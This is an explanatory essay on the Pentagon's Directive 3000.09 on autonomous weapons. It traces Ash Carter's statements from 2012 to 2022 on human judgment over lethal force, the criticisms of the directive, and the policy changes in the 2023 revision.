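# Ash Carter on human judgment over lethal autonomous weapons, 2012–2022, and US policy since

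## What the 2012 Pentagon directive required and allowed

On 21 November 2012 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) issued the first policy any country had published on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human help. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it. The policy, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is an internal order that binds only the Pentagon, including the armed services. Officers, campaigners and diplomats have argued over its meaning ever since, and Carter returned to the subject as Secretary of Defense in 2016 and in an essay in 2022.

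Carter was a physicist with an Oxford doctorate. According to *Ash Carter*, the Department of Defense's official biography, he was its acquisition chief (2009–2011), Deputy Secretary (2011–2013) and Secretary (2015–2017). He then directed a research center at Harvard. He died in October 2022.

Carter later gave his own reasons for the policy, but the closest thing to an official history is a paper the US delegation submitted to UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). According to that paper, a Pentagon working group reviewed how the services had used autonomy in weapons, what they had learned, and how they might use it next. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on policy in the Pentagon, led the group, according to C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019). By then, Patriot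 air-defense batteries had shot down friendly aircraft, and in 2005 the Pentagon had canceled a small cruise missile designed to circle a battlefield looking for tanks and missile launchers, amid doubts about its reliability and legality. An article in The New Atlantis (2015) describes at least a decade of internal debate, with much of the military resisting. Outside pressure was only beginning. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a worldwide ban two days before Carter signed the directive, too late to have prompted it.

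### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classifies weapon systems mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. A supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.

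A semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end of its flight. The category also includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, provided their crews follow tactics that make it likely that the seeker will find only the intended targets when it switches on.

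The directive can class a decades-old drone with a stored list of radar signals as autonomous and a missile full of new software as semi-autonomous, because the classes don't depend on technical sophistication. The directive's exclusions include cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser.

### Duties that applied to every weapon

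The directive required both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not define "appropriate". A weapon complied if its design made such judgment possible. A separate clause required anyone who authorized, directed or carried out the use of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

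The testing requirements were more exact. Developers had to show that a weapon worked as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and make it robust against failures that could lead it to hit the wrong thing or let an outsider take it over. The weapon had to finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or request new instructions from the operator. The United States paper gives an example of why the time limit matters. If the two sides agree to a cease-fire after a commander has authorized an attack, a strike on the authorized target becomes unintended. Later software changes required new tests to check that the safety features still worked and to see how the weapon behaved in any operating state the change had created.

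The directive also required the interface between operator and machine to be readily understandable to trained operators, give them traceable feedback on the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

### Two routes to approval

What set the 2012 directive apart from ordinary weapons rules was a second route to approval. Three uses could go through the Pentagon's normal acquisition process:

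- Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. If they were on an unmanned platform and it lost its communications, they must not go on to select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a manned installation, or the manned vehicle or ship that carries them, against attacks that leave very little time or arrive in overwhelming numbers. They must never select humans as targets.
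- Autonomous weapons that act only on materiel (equipment, as opposed to people), with force that is neither lethal nor kinetic. The directive's example is electronic attack, in some of its forms.

Any other use needed senior review. Three officials had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics (Carter's post until 2011), and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer.

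At the first review, the three reviewers had to establish five things: that the design allowed for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon would finish an engagement within the commander's intended time or break it off, that its safeguards minimized the chance or consequences of failure, that test plans existed, and that lawyers had done a preliminary review. The second review assessed results against six conditions, including that tests had measured the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, that adequate training and doctrine were in use, and that lawyers had completed their review. Research and early prototypes preceded the first review and did not require either one.

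The directive required approval for a weapon's use as well as its hardware. A commander in the field could not modify or employ a weapon in a way that took it outside the three listed uses unless senior officials had first reviewed and approved it for that purpose.

In cases of "urgent military operational need," the three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who in 2012 was Carter, to waive the review's requirements other than the legal review.

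### Four weapons sorted

A homing missile that a pilot fires at an enemy aircraft is semi-autonomous under the directive because the pilot chose the aircraft, so it needs no senior review. This is true even though the missile steers itself and the pilot may be unable to call it back.

The Phalanx, a defensive gun the US Navy has had on ships since 1980, fully meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon when it is set to automatic. A sailor normally controls it, but when too many missiles are coming in for a person to track, the operator can switch it to a mode in which it shoots at anything with a certain speed, altitude and radar signature (Scharre, 2018, *Army of None*). The directive exempts it from senior review because it is supervised, defends the manned ship that carries it, and fires at incoming weapons. The same gun on a ship with no crew would not be exempt, because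 the 2012 exemption covers only manned platforms.

A radar jammer that chooses on its own which signals to jam is also autonomous. The third exemption covers it because it acts on equipment and destroys nothing. If an operator picks the radar to jam, the jammer is semi-autonomous and is exempt for that reason instead.

The munition that searches an area is the one that needs senior review. Israel's Harpy is the standard example. A commander who thinks that there are enemy radars somewhere in a region launches it, and it circles for hours, compares the emissions it picks up with a stored library, and dives on a match. Nobody has selected that particular radar. The Harpy is not defending a base or ship, and it attacks with explosives. (The glossary does count anti-radiation weapons as a form of electronic attack, but that does not help the Harpy, because the third exemption is only for force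 that is non-lethal and non-kinetic.)

Scharre compares the Harpy with the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, which homes on the same kind of target. A pilot fires the American missile at a radar already known to be there. Both weapons find their way to a transmitter unaided, but under the directive they differ in what the person knew and decided before launch.

### A review that many people took for a ban

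The Harpy example also shows that the directive contained a procedure for approving lethal autonomous weapons, and so did not ban them. Nor did it require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement before it happens. The phrase does not appear in the text. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy in 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional. In the 2018 paper, American diplomats likewise called the wording "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting.

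Yet the opposite reading took hold within days. Wired's headline said that a human would always decide when a robot kills you, and the magazine Reason published *Pentagon Says Armed Drones Will Always Be Under Human Control*. A Pentagon spokesman, James Gregory, tried to correct the record. The review process "doesn't really impose a moratorium on anything", he said, as quoted in *Foust's case for killer robots engaged* from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group. The misreading persisted, and as late as March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) was still telling members of Congress that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

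Military officers made the same mistake, and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies collected examples in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). Colonel Marc Pelini, who ran requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in 2021 that policy required him to have a human authorize each engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said he thought current policy required a human in any decision to use lethal force against a person. Pelini's claim is the stranger of the two, because defending a manned base against a swarm of drones is close to what the directive exempted from senior review.

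The mistake of reading the directive as a ban had some basis in the text. A lethal autonomous weapon outside the narrow defensive exemption needed three signatures to enter formal development, and a default of "no" can look much like a ban. The record then seemed to support that reading. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review (quoted in Human Rights Watch 2023), and in 2022 Allen reported that no Pentagon organization had even tried.

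Allen took the lack of submissions as proof of how demanding the review was. That may be right, but other explanations fit equally well. Officers who thought such weapons were banned would not have proposed one, and Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon did think so. Developers whose weapons counted as semi-autonomous had no reason to apply. The lack of submissions also does not show that the review ever stopped a weapon.

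### Criticisms and replies

Human Rights Watch was among those who read the directive as a prohibition. Its 2013 briefing paper, *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, welcomed the text as "in effect a moratorium" and credited it with a basic requirement for a human "in the loop". The paper's criticisms follow from that reading, since a moratorium is worth little if it can lapse or if officials can lift it. The directive would expire on 21 November 2022 unless the Pentagon reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. Human Rights Watch also counted senior review as one waiver, and the exception for urgent need as a loophole within that waiver.

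The Department of Defense amended *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on 8 May 2017. It described the revisions, labelled "Change 1", as administrative updates to titles and references. The standard, the three classes, the exemptions and the review did not change. The amendment did remove the expiry clause, so the directive did not lapse in November 2022 and remained in force until a new version replaced it two months later.

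The objection to the waivers is partly right. Senior review was the regular route for weapons outside the three exempt uses, and calling it a waiver wrongly assumes that the directive banned them. The objection does hold for the urgent-need exception. The directive does not define "urgent", and a waiver could have put a weapon into the field without the test results that the three officials would otherwise have had to see. Human Rights Watch also noted that the directive did not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which was then running its own drone strikes, and that self-restraint might not survive if other countries went ahead. The directive addresses neither point, and senior Pentagon officials have since said that competitors could compel the United States to build such weapons.

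The physicist Mark Gubrud criticized the directive as a policy of full speed ahead, where Human Rights Watch had seen a moratorium. He thought the real gap was in the semi-autonomous class. Gubrud (2015) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a weapon in that class may have every technical ability of an autonomous one, provided that a person has "selected" the target. The directive's glossary defines selection only as the determination that a target is to be engaged. It leaves open whether a person may select by name, type, place or behavior, and how long before the attack the person may do so.

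His test case was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which by his account could steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet and identify which ship to hit, without contact with any person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, so it needed no senior review. Scharre describes it differently. A person finds a particular enemy ship, perhaps by satellite, and sends the missile after it, and the missile works out only the route.

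In reply to Gubrud, Scharre and Horowitz suggested defining semi-autonomous weapons by the targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged", which focuses on the person's decision rather than on whether a machine can decide anything. They added that torpedoes had been homing on the noise of ships' propellers since the Second World War. If such weapons counted as autonomous, they argued, the world had lived with autonomous weapons for seventy years and the debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the debate was about the future.

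He overstates his case when he calls the class a green light, because semi-autonomous weapons still had to meet the judgment standard and testing requirements and go through the ordinary legal review. But he seems to be right about the definition. The new wording moves the question from "selected" to "decided", and neither word limits how large an area a missile may search, or for how long, to find the target someone had in mind.

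The broadest complaint was that the directive's central standard was vague. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen supervised weapons would be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgment. The United States replied at UN talks in Geneva on whether to restrict such weapons, where many delegations wanted to require "meaningful human control". In the US delegation's opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), Michael Meier objected that this phrase was subjective. He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people shape what a weapon does throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack. He added that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" future autonomous weapons. According to Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, a campaigner's report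 on the meeting, the delegation also said that no single standard could fit every case and that policy had to stay flexible.

According to the 2018 paper, the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the kind of fighting. Less involvement may be better against incoming missiles, because a machine is faster and more accurate than a gunner. An operator can also have full control of a weapon while exercising hardly any judgment, for example by pressing a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike.

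That last example shows a weakness in the directive. A weapon whose operator approves every target by reflex counts as semi-autonomous, so it would never have come before the three senior officials. And "appropriate" is no less subjective than "meaningful". Scharre, who led the drafting, conceded much of this to C4ISRNET in 2019. He said the directive gave the Pentagon a process for thinking about new weapons but did not settle its policy on autonomy and human control. The reviewers would have to decide whether one person may watch over a dozen weapons, and by 2022 no one had brought them a case.

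## What Carter promised as Secretary and how he later explained it

When Carter became Secretary of Defense in 2015, no weapon had gone through senior review. Under his own directive, three officials could approve a lethal autonomous weapon, but when asked whether the United States would ever field one, he said it would not.

### Three statements from 2016

On 15 September 2016, Carter spoke to two reporters while flying home to Washington from Austin and San Francisco, where he had been trying to interest technology companies in defense work. He said that in the use of force, "there will never be true autonomy, because there'll be human beings ...". Breaking Defense's *Killer Robots? 'Never,' Defense Secretary Carter Says* printed the last three words in parentheses, which usually means the reporter supplied them. OODA Loop's *Killer Robots? 'Never,' Defense Secretary Carter Says* (2016)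 reposted the passage the next day with the parentheses, and Inverse's *U.S. Army Won't Make Autonomous Killer Robots* used square brackets instead.

Without those three words, Carter promised only that human beings would be involved in some way. He may well have said something on the plane that justified the insertion. But the phrase was deliberately left out of the 2012 directive, and Carter himself later rejected it.

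The rest of the interview is also evidence against it. The reporter asked whether insisting on human control amounted to unilateral disarmament. "Whether it's a subordinate command, a manned aircraft, or an autonomous system", Carter answered, you want whatever you send to use force to act on the information it finds on the spot, and you give it orders and instructions that keep it within the law of war and American doctrine. (The reporter inserted "in advance" here as well, which giving orders already implies.) So in the interview that was headlined "Never", Carter talked about sending an autonomous system to use force.

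He also said that autonomy would arrive in other uses before lethal ones. In the near and middle term, he expected machines to scan networks for weak points, check incoming traffic and do other work that cyber-defense analysts did by hand, and he mentioned electronic warfare as well. None of this conflicted with the directive, which did not cover cyber weapons and exempted some electronic attack from senior review.

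Six weeks later, on 28 October, Carter spoke at a conference at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He began, "I'll repeat yet again, since it keeps coming up", and said the Pentagon would "always have a human being in decision-making about the use of force", according to the official text, *Secretary of Defense Speech* (2016). A press report, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited*, records a much stronger promise, that a human being would be "in charge of the decision". A person who approves a mission plan the night before is "in" the decision-making, but the dispute was over whether that person is in charge of what a missile hits the next morning.

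The last of the three statements is the weakest, because it only predicts what the public will demand. On 14 November Carter appeared with Jeffrey Goldberg, editor-in-chief of The Atlantic, at a forum in Washington, which Cronk (2016) covered for the Pentagon's news service in *Carter*. *The Need for a Human in the Loop*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying there, "I'm certain our public will insist on a human being involved". The word "loop" again appears in the headline, not in Carter's quoted words.

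### The Third Offset Strategy

Carter had a practical reason to keep repeating himself: he was also funding autonomy. In Pentagon usage, an "offset" is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's strengths, and the Third Offset Strategy was a search for the next one. CSIS's *Assessing the Third Offset Strategy* (2016) explains that the search began because the United States was losing the advantage in conventional war that networks and precision weapons had given it for thirty years. *Secretary Carter Working to Build Bridges Between DOD and Civilian Scientists* (Thomas, 2016) reports that the Pentagon had been promoting the strategy for nearly two years when Carter spoke at CSIS.

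Carter admitted in that speech that nobody knew which technology would provide the advantage, so the Pentagon was funding many. He requested $72 billion for all research and development for one year. ExecutiveGov reported a narrower figure of $18 billion for new technology, with $3 billion of it for human-machine combat teams over five years. According to Breaking Defense, artificial intelligence was central to the plan, as a complement to human judgment. Carter's examples at CSIS included swarming drones and a project to fit an existing Army missile with an existing seeker so that it could hit moving ships up to 300 kilometers from the coast.

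His deputy, Robert Work, ran much of this effort and described the limit more carefully than Carter, who had said "never" without exception. In remarks the NZ Herald reported, Work said the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to a machine except in things that happen faster than a human can react. That exception roughly matches the directive's allowance for guns that defend ships and bases.

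Carter also did not write "never" into policy. As Secretary, he could have had the directive amended to forbid what he said would not happen, but the text did not change during his term. His successors inherited a directive that set out a review procedure but did not ban it.

### Explanations from Harvard

After leaving office, Carter directed the Belfer Center at Harvard and kept discussing the directive for five years. He gave his least precise account of it in an August 2018 lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign-policy forum, which the center published as the essay *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*. He dated the directive to "2013 or 2014" and described it as a rule that for every system able to execute or assist lethal force "there must be a human being making the decision". He said there would be "no literal autonomy" and that this was the written policy.

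Carter had described a stricter rule than the actual one. The directive required designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and in the same year the United States told UN delegates that some functions "might be better performed by a computer than a human being". The error mattered because some Google employees had refused to work on artificial intelligence for the Pentagon, and the first reason Carter gave them to reconsider was that his directive governed the department. Anyone he persuaded would have been relying on his misstatement of the rule.

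Ten months later, in GZERO Media's *What Makes a Superpower?* (2019), Carter told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that the US military would have no autonomous lethal weapons and that a human being would always be involved in the decision. Bremmer asked what would happen when such weapons fought each other too fast for anyone to step in. "I didn't say a person in the loop", Carter replied. He had said a person would be involved in decision-making, which often meant "setting the rules by which the machine will then proceed". He gave the example of a guided missile, where he writes the program and authorizes the launch, but the seeker does the calculations that bring the missile to its target. "I'm not in the loop, but I am responsible for the decision making", he said.

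He held the same position afterwards. Just before the 2020 election, he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *The Future of AI, Ethics, and Defense*, that a human had to take part in the decision "at some stage", though not "like a chip in a circuit diagram".

Carter gave the fullest version in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Carter 2022), published in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in the spring of 2022, a few months before he died. He recalls that when he conceived the directive, he pictured himself in front of the cameras the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders. Reporters ask who is responsible, and he answers, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." He thought the public would rightly find that answer immoral. He had already told the same story in the Aspen lecture and to Bremmer.

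Carter argued against requiring a person to approve each strike. Requiring a "man in the loop" would be "technically ignorant and utterly infeasible", he wrote, because the machine is meant to work faster and more accurately than people, often with no contact with them. The directive's wording was meant to leave room for more practical forms of human judgment, built into the weapon.

### The controls he proposed

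Most of the essay is about what those practical forms might be. Carter takes the algorithm, the data and the application in turn.

Carter wanted ethics to be one of the design requirements for algorithms from the start. In his experience, engineers would say that this could not be done, but they usually found a way once the buyer refused to buy without it. He also wanted checks on the design process, modeled on the rules for handling nuclear weapons. Two people rated in the same specialty must be present whenever anyone moves, repairs or even touches a bomb, and Carter could not be alone with one even as Secretary of Defense. For software, the lesson is that equally qualified people should check each other's work, not that two officers would approve each shot. He cited the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. As he tells it, the makers gave up a requirement for two redundant sensors and the regulator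 failed to check the change thoroughly. Because companies guard their code from competitors, he thought government should help to certify it. He would also use a second AI to search large numbers of test runs for odd behavior.

The data needs its own audit. Auditors ask where it came from, who labeled it, whether it is out of date, and whether any part of it is very sparse, as data on minorities often is. They check the data used to train the system, the data it will process in use, and how well the two match. Carter acknowledged that bad data may still give useful hints, but said nobody should base a decision on it when lives are at stake.

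How much of this a system needs depends on its application. An advertiser loses very little by showing an ad to the wrong person. Carter placed the use of force, along with policing and health care, among the applications where mistakes are most serious.

These controls are sensible, and several resemble the testing that the directive already required, but almost all of them apply before launch. The essay does not address how large an area a weapon may search, for how long, or how specific a person must be about the target, which were the questions that had divided the directive's critics and defenders.

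### What "never" could have meant

Carter's promise could mean at least three things: a person approves each strike, a person sets limits beforehand and the machine works within them, or a person is always accountable for the result.

There is little evidence that Carter meant a person would approve each strike, and much of it comes from a reporter's parentheses and a magazine's headline rather than his own words. The exception is the Aspen lecture, where he spoke of a human being "making the decision", but even there he may have meant the decision to launch, as he plainly did when he talked to Bremmer ten months later.

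Limits set beforehand fit Carter's explanations far better. He described such limits in September 2016, using the example of the subordinate that acts on its own knowledge under orders, and again in 2019, using the example of the missile. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, used similar language in April 2016. It called continued human involvement in lethal force essential and said in the same statement that this did not mean supervising weapons in real time. CNAS (2016) also said, more plainly than Carter ever did, that the limits must be tight enough to keep a failure from becoming a catastrophe.

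The guided missile is also an easy example, because the person who fires it has usually chosen the target. A weapon like the Harpy is harder to judge because it finds its own target, though a person still sets its limits beforehand. If setting those limits is enough human involvement, Carter's promise permits weapons that most of his listeners thought he was ruling out.

From 2018 on, the only idea Carter included in every version of his explanation was that a person must answer for the result. At Stanford, in about October 2019, he said that those who develop a weapon and those who use it would share responsibility for harm, but that "at the end of the day, somebody is responsible", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Former Secretary of Defense Ash Carter Reflects on Government and Tech*. He evidently cared about this most. It is a weak restriction on weapons, because a government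 can hold someone answerable for any weapon, including one that chooses its own targets.

Carter apparently did not change his mind about the loop. His comparison with a subordinate predates his rejection of the phrase by almost three years, and the two are consistent. He was most precise when someone asked him a hard question. It is only half true that he spoke loosely in public and precisely in print, because the Aspen lecture is in print and the *Daedalus* essay opens by repeating the absolute promise before it explains the promise away.

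Carter did change his mind about whether AI decisions had to be explainable. In 2018 he said that engineers who claimed nobody could trace how their system reached a conclusion should redesign it. He told Bremmer that being able to trace a decision back had to be a design criterion. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had similarly said in 2016 that machines should keep a permanent, comprehensible record of their reasoning. By 2022 Carter called literal transparency "completely impractical" and wrote that it was usually impossible to untangle the steps behind an AI's inference. In the essay, audits and double checks replace the explanation he had earlier demanded.

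### "Truly autonomous" and the directive

In the essay, Carter says that as Secretary he answered that the Pentagon "would not deploy or use truly autonomous systems in the application of lethal force". In the next sentence he says he had established the official policy in 2012, as though one followed from the other.

The claim is false if "truly autonomous" means what "autonomous" means in the directive. The Navy's Phalanx gun already met that definition in its automatic mode, and senior review existed so that officials could approve others. Carter seems to have meant something else. In the essay, he explains "autonomously" as operating without communication with humans, which would make an ordinary homing missile autonomous but not a closely watched Phalanx. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of whether they communicate with humans.

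The promise therefore depends on the word "truly", which Carter never defined. The most natural guess is that a truly autonomous weapon is one for which no person has set limits and no person will be held responsible. The United States could safely promise never to use such a weapon, since no armed force would want one. In a monograph urging the Pentagon to adopt rules for employing lethal autonomous weapons, Deveraux (2026) takes this reasoning further, arguing that humans are always in control of these weapons because humans design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them. On that view, the United States could use any autonomous weapon without breaking Carter's promise.

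Carter also wrote in his essay that the Pentagon had "reissued and refined" the guidance several times since 2012. By then the Pentagon had amended the directive itself only once, in 2017.

### Rivals with fewer scruples

While Carter was promising restraint, Frank Kendall, who held Carter's old post in charge of buying weapons, was publicly asking what disadvantage that restraint might bring. That post made him one of the three officials whose approval a lethal autonomous weapon would have needed. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports a talk he gave that August. Kendall had watched an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret, aimed, and then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing", he said. He expected that others would do it, and would decide faster because they worried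 less about killing civilians.

Kendall described American policy as "meaningful human control", a phrase the US delegation in Geneva had objected to that year, but admitted he could not say what it covered. He asked whether it included a missile that searches a few hundred square meters for an armored vehicle and attacks the one it finds. Army leaders answered that American soldiers would not give up protecting civilians. General David Perkins, who ran Army training and doctrine, said an artillery shell is autonomous once it leaves the barrel, even if a school bus then drives into its path. A Pentagon spokesman added that Kendall had never proposed a change of policy.

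In *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics* (2016), Brecher, Niemi and Hill describe the worry as a prisoner's dilemma. Two armies each choose between full autonomy and human control, which includes any human step, even a bare approval to fire. Both would rather not risk losing command of their own machines. But an army that keeps human control while its enemy does not will decide more slowly and depend on radio links that the enemy can attack. Each side fears that position, so both choose autonomy.

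Brecher and colleagues think better information would help the two sides cooperate, which makes the game they describe more like a stag hunt, where each player is content to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so knowing the other's plans changes nothing. Inspections and treaties can work in a stag hunt, which is a reason to doubt their advice to stay out of any binding ban. Their answer is that Russia and China mind autonomy less than Americans do and may not want to hold back at all. They also misread the directive, which they thought confined fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal force. They asked for a revision allowing lethal autonomy subject to prudent human judgment, which is close to what senior review already offered.

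The *Breaking Defense* reporter put this argument to Carter on the plane, and he replied with the comparison to a subordinate. At the 2020 panel the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin raised it again, noting that AI with human control built in may be slower than an adversary's. Carter talked about the value of government and did not address speed. He finally answered the argument in the essay, writing that he did not expect China or other opponents to share American scruples, but denying that this would put the United States at a disadvantage, because "good engineering design can accommodate both high performance and good ethics".

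That reply fails if Carter had promised that a person would approve every strike, because no engineering will make people think at machine speed or restore a jammed link. It works if he had promised only that a person would set the limits beforehand, because the weapon could then fire as fast as its rival and would need no link. The remaining disadvantage would be the time and money spent on testing and audits. Carter could be relaxed about rivals because he was proposing to give up little that they would have.

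### Excusing a tragic error

The other objection starts from Carter's own press conference. Near the end of the essay, he writes that "occasional tragic outcomes are defensible if these techniques have been used with care". But a Secretary who tells reporters that bystanders died even though the algorithm passed its audits and two teams checked it comes rather close to saying that the machine did it.

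Asked what could ethically justify the risk of a terrible error, Carter wrote, "In one sense, nothing, of course." He had given his best answer at the 2020 panel, where he said that if a strike killed women and children, he would feel responsible and could not blame the machine. But he could show what his people had done to prevent it, and a judge, a jury or reporters at a press conference might accept that they had made a reasonable effort. He thought it would be indefensible to field a weapon without that effort.

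Saying "the machine did it" ends the questioning, whereas an account of the tests leads to further questions, which may show that someone was negligent. Courts treat the makers of cars and drugs in much the same way. But this standard leaves nobody to blame when everyone has been careful. Carter himself says that it is unreasonable to blame the vendor or the user of a system unless someone can show negligence. In a philosophical paper, Schieman, an Army officer who writes on the ethics of these weapons, describes the resulting worry that, after a war crime, it may not be just to hold the engineers, the commander or the machine to account.

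Carter would have to argue that a leader can answer for a death without being to blame for it, as ministers and captains sometimes do. He felt that burden himself, and told Bremmer that a huge weight came off him on the day he left office. But he never said who below the Secretary would answer for a particular weapon. Once he had given up on tracing an AI's reasoning, whoever faced the reporters could describe how carefully the Pentagon had built the weapon and still be unable to explain why it had struck that house.

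## What the 2023 revision kept and changed

On 25 January 2023, three months after Carter's death, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of his directive. Pentagon rules require officials to reissue, update or cancel a directive after about ten years. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release. *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also cited changes in the department and in the world.

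The Pentagon had changed since 2012. In 2018 it divided Carter's old post, acquisition chief, into two jobs. That post had been one of the three that had to approve a weapon. The Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and opened a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. Horowitz later wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown how jamming disrupts remotely piloted weapons, and that AI had made possible some of what had been science fiction in 2012. He also hoped to end the confusion over whether the directive banned anything.

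Officials presented the 2023 revision as a small change. One called it "a clarification, not a major change" in the Pentagon's own news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Horowitz said much the same in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. That description fits the directive's core, but several other clauses changed considerably.

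### The unchanged core

The Department of Defense kept the requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and again left "appropriate" undefined. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) observes that changing this phrase would have been very significant because American diplomats had built their position at the UN around it. The definition of an autonomous weapon system also stayed the same in substance.

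Three senior officials must still approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the Chairman in 2012) must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

The 2023 revision shortened the 2012 directive's "human operator" to "operator". A computer still cannot fill the role, because the glossaries of both versions define an operator as a person.

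### Tighter limits and clearer definitions

A weapon must now complete its engagements within the geographic area its commander intends, as well as within the intended time, or else break off or get further instructions from the operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. This partly answers the complaint that the 2012 directive did not limit how far a missile might search. But the commander still chooses the limit, and the directive sets no maximum, so a munition like the Harpy could search an entire province if its commander intended it to.

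Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target groups" the most significant clarification in the document. The 2012 directive let an operator select such groups for a semi-autonomous weapon but never defined them. Under the new glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla qualifies, but not a model of tank, so an operator can no longer "select" every tank of one model in a valley and call the weapon semi-autonomous. This closes part of the gap Mark Gubrud had found. His test case, the anti-ship missile, would probably remain semi-autonomous even as he described it, because a person could select an enemy fleet and let the missile choose a ship.

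The glossary also redefines target selection. In 2012, the Department of Defense defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Because a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets by itself, the new definition makes it harder to distinguish the person's role from the machine's.

Noah Tan tests the definition of a target group with a hypothetical case in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which Just Security published in July 2026, after the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. Tan thinks that letting the drones search the area for individual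 tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it would be unclear whether the commander was responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

A drone that cannot tell the chosen tanks from others of the same model is searching for targets by type, which the definition rules out, even though the commander chose those tanks and they are the same tanks after they scatter. The condition on homing munitions that lock on after launch, which the revision kept, supports this stricter reading because it requires that the seeker be likely to find only the selected targets. That is less likely after twenty minutes, once the formation has scattered. If designers still build a swarm to keep searching, it is safer to classify it as autonomous, and it should go to senior review. The directive does not settle the point, and Tan wants the Pentagon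 to define how tightly bounded a group must be.

### New duties for developers and reviewers

The AI principles, which the directive now includes in full, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the "responsible" principle, Pentagon personnel remain responsible for developing and using AI. Under the "governable" principle, the Pentagon must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is hard to see how the second of these applies to Horowitz's example of a future missile that uses AI to find its target and can't be overruled after launch. Perhaps software that makes the missile break off its attack by itself would be enough, but the principle does not specify this.

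A separate clause requires designers to use, as appropriate, technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Carter demanded explanations in 2018 but had given up on literal transparency by 2022, so the revision is closer to his earlier view on this point.

The revision also gives reviewers more to check. Before development, they must verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they must see evidence that programmers can change the system fast enough to correct bad behavior discovered later. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. An existing weapon made autonomous also needs review, unless its use is exempt. "Fielding" now covers any operational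 use, including of prototypes, which removes any doubt about whether the pre-fielding review applies to them.

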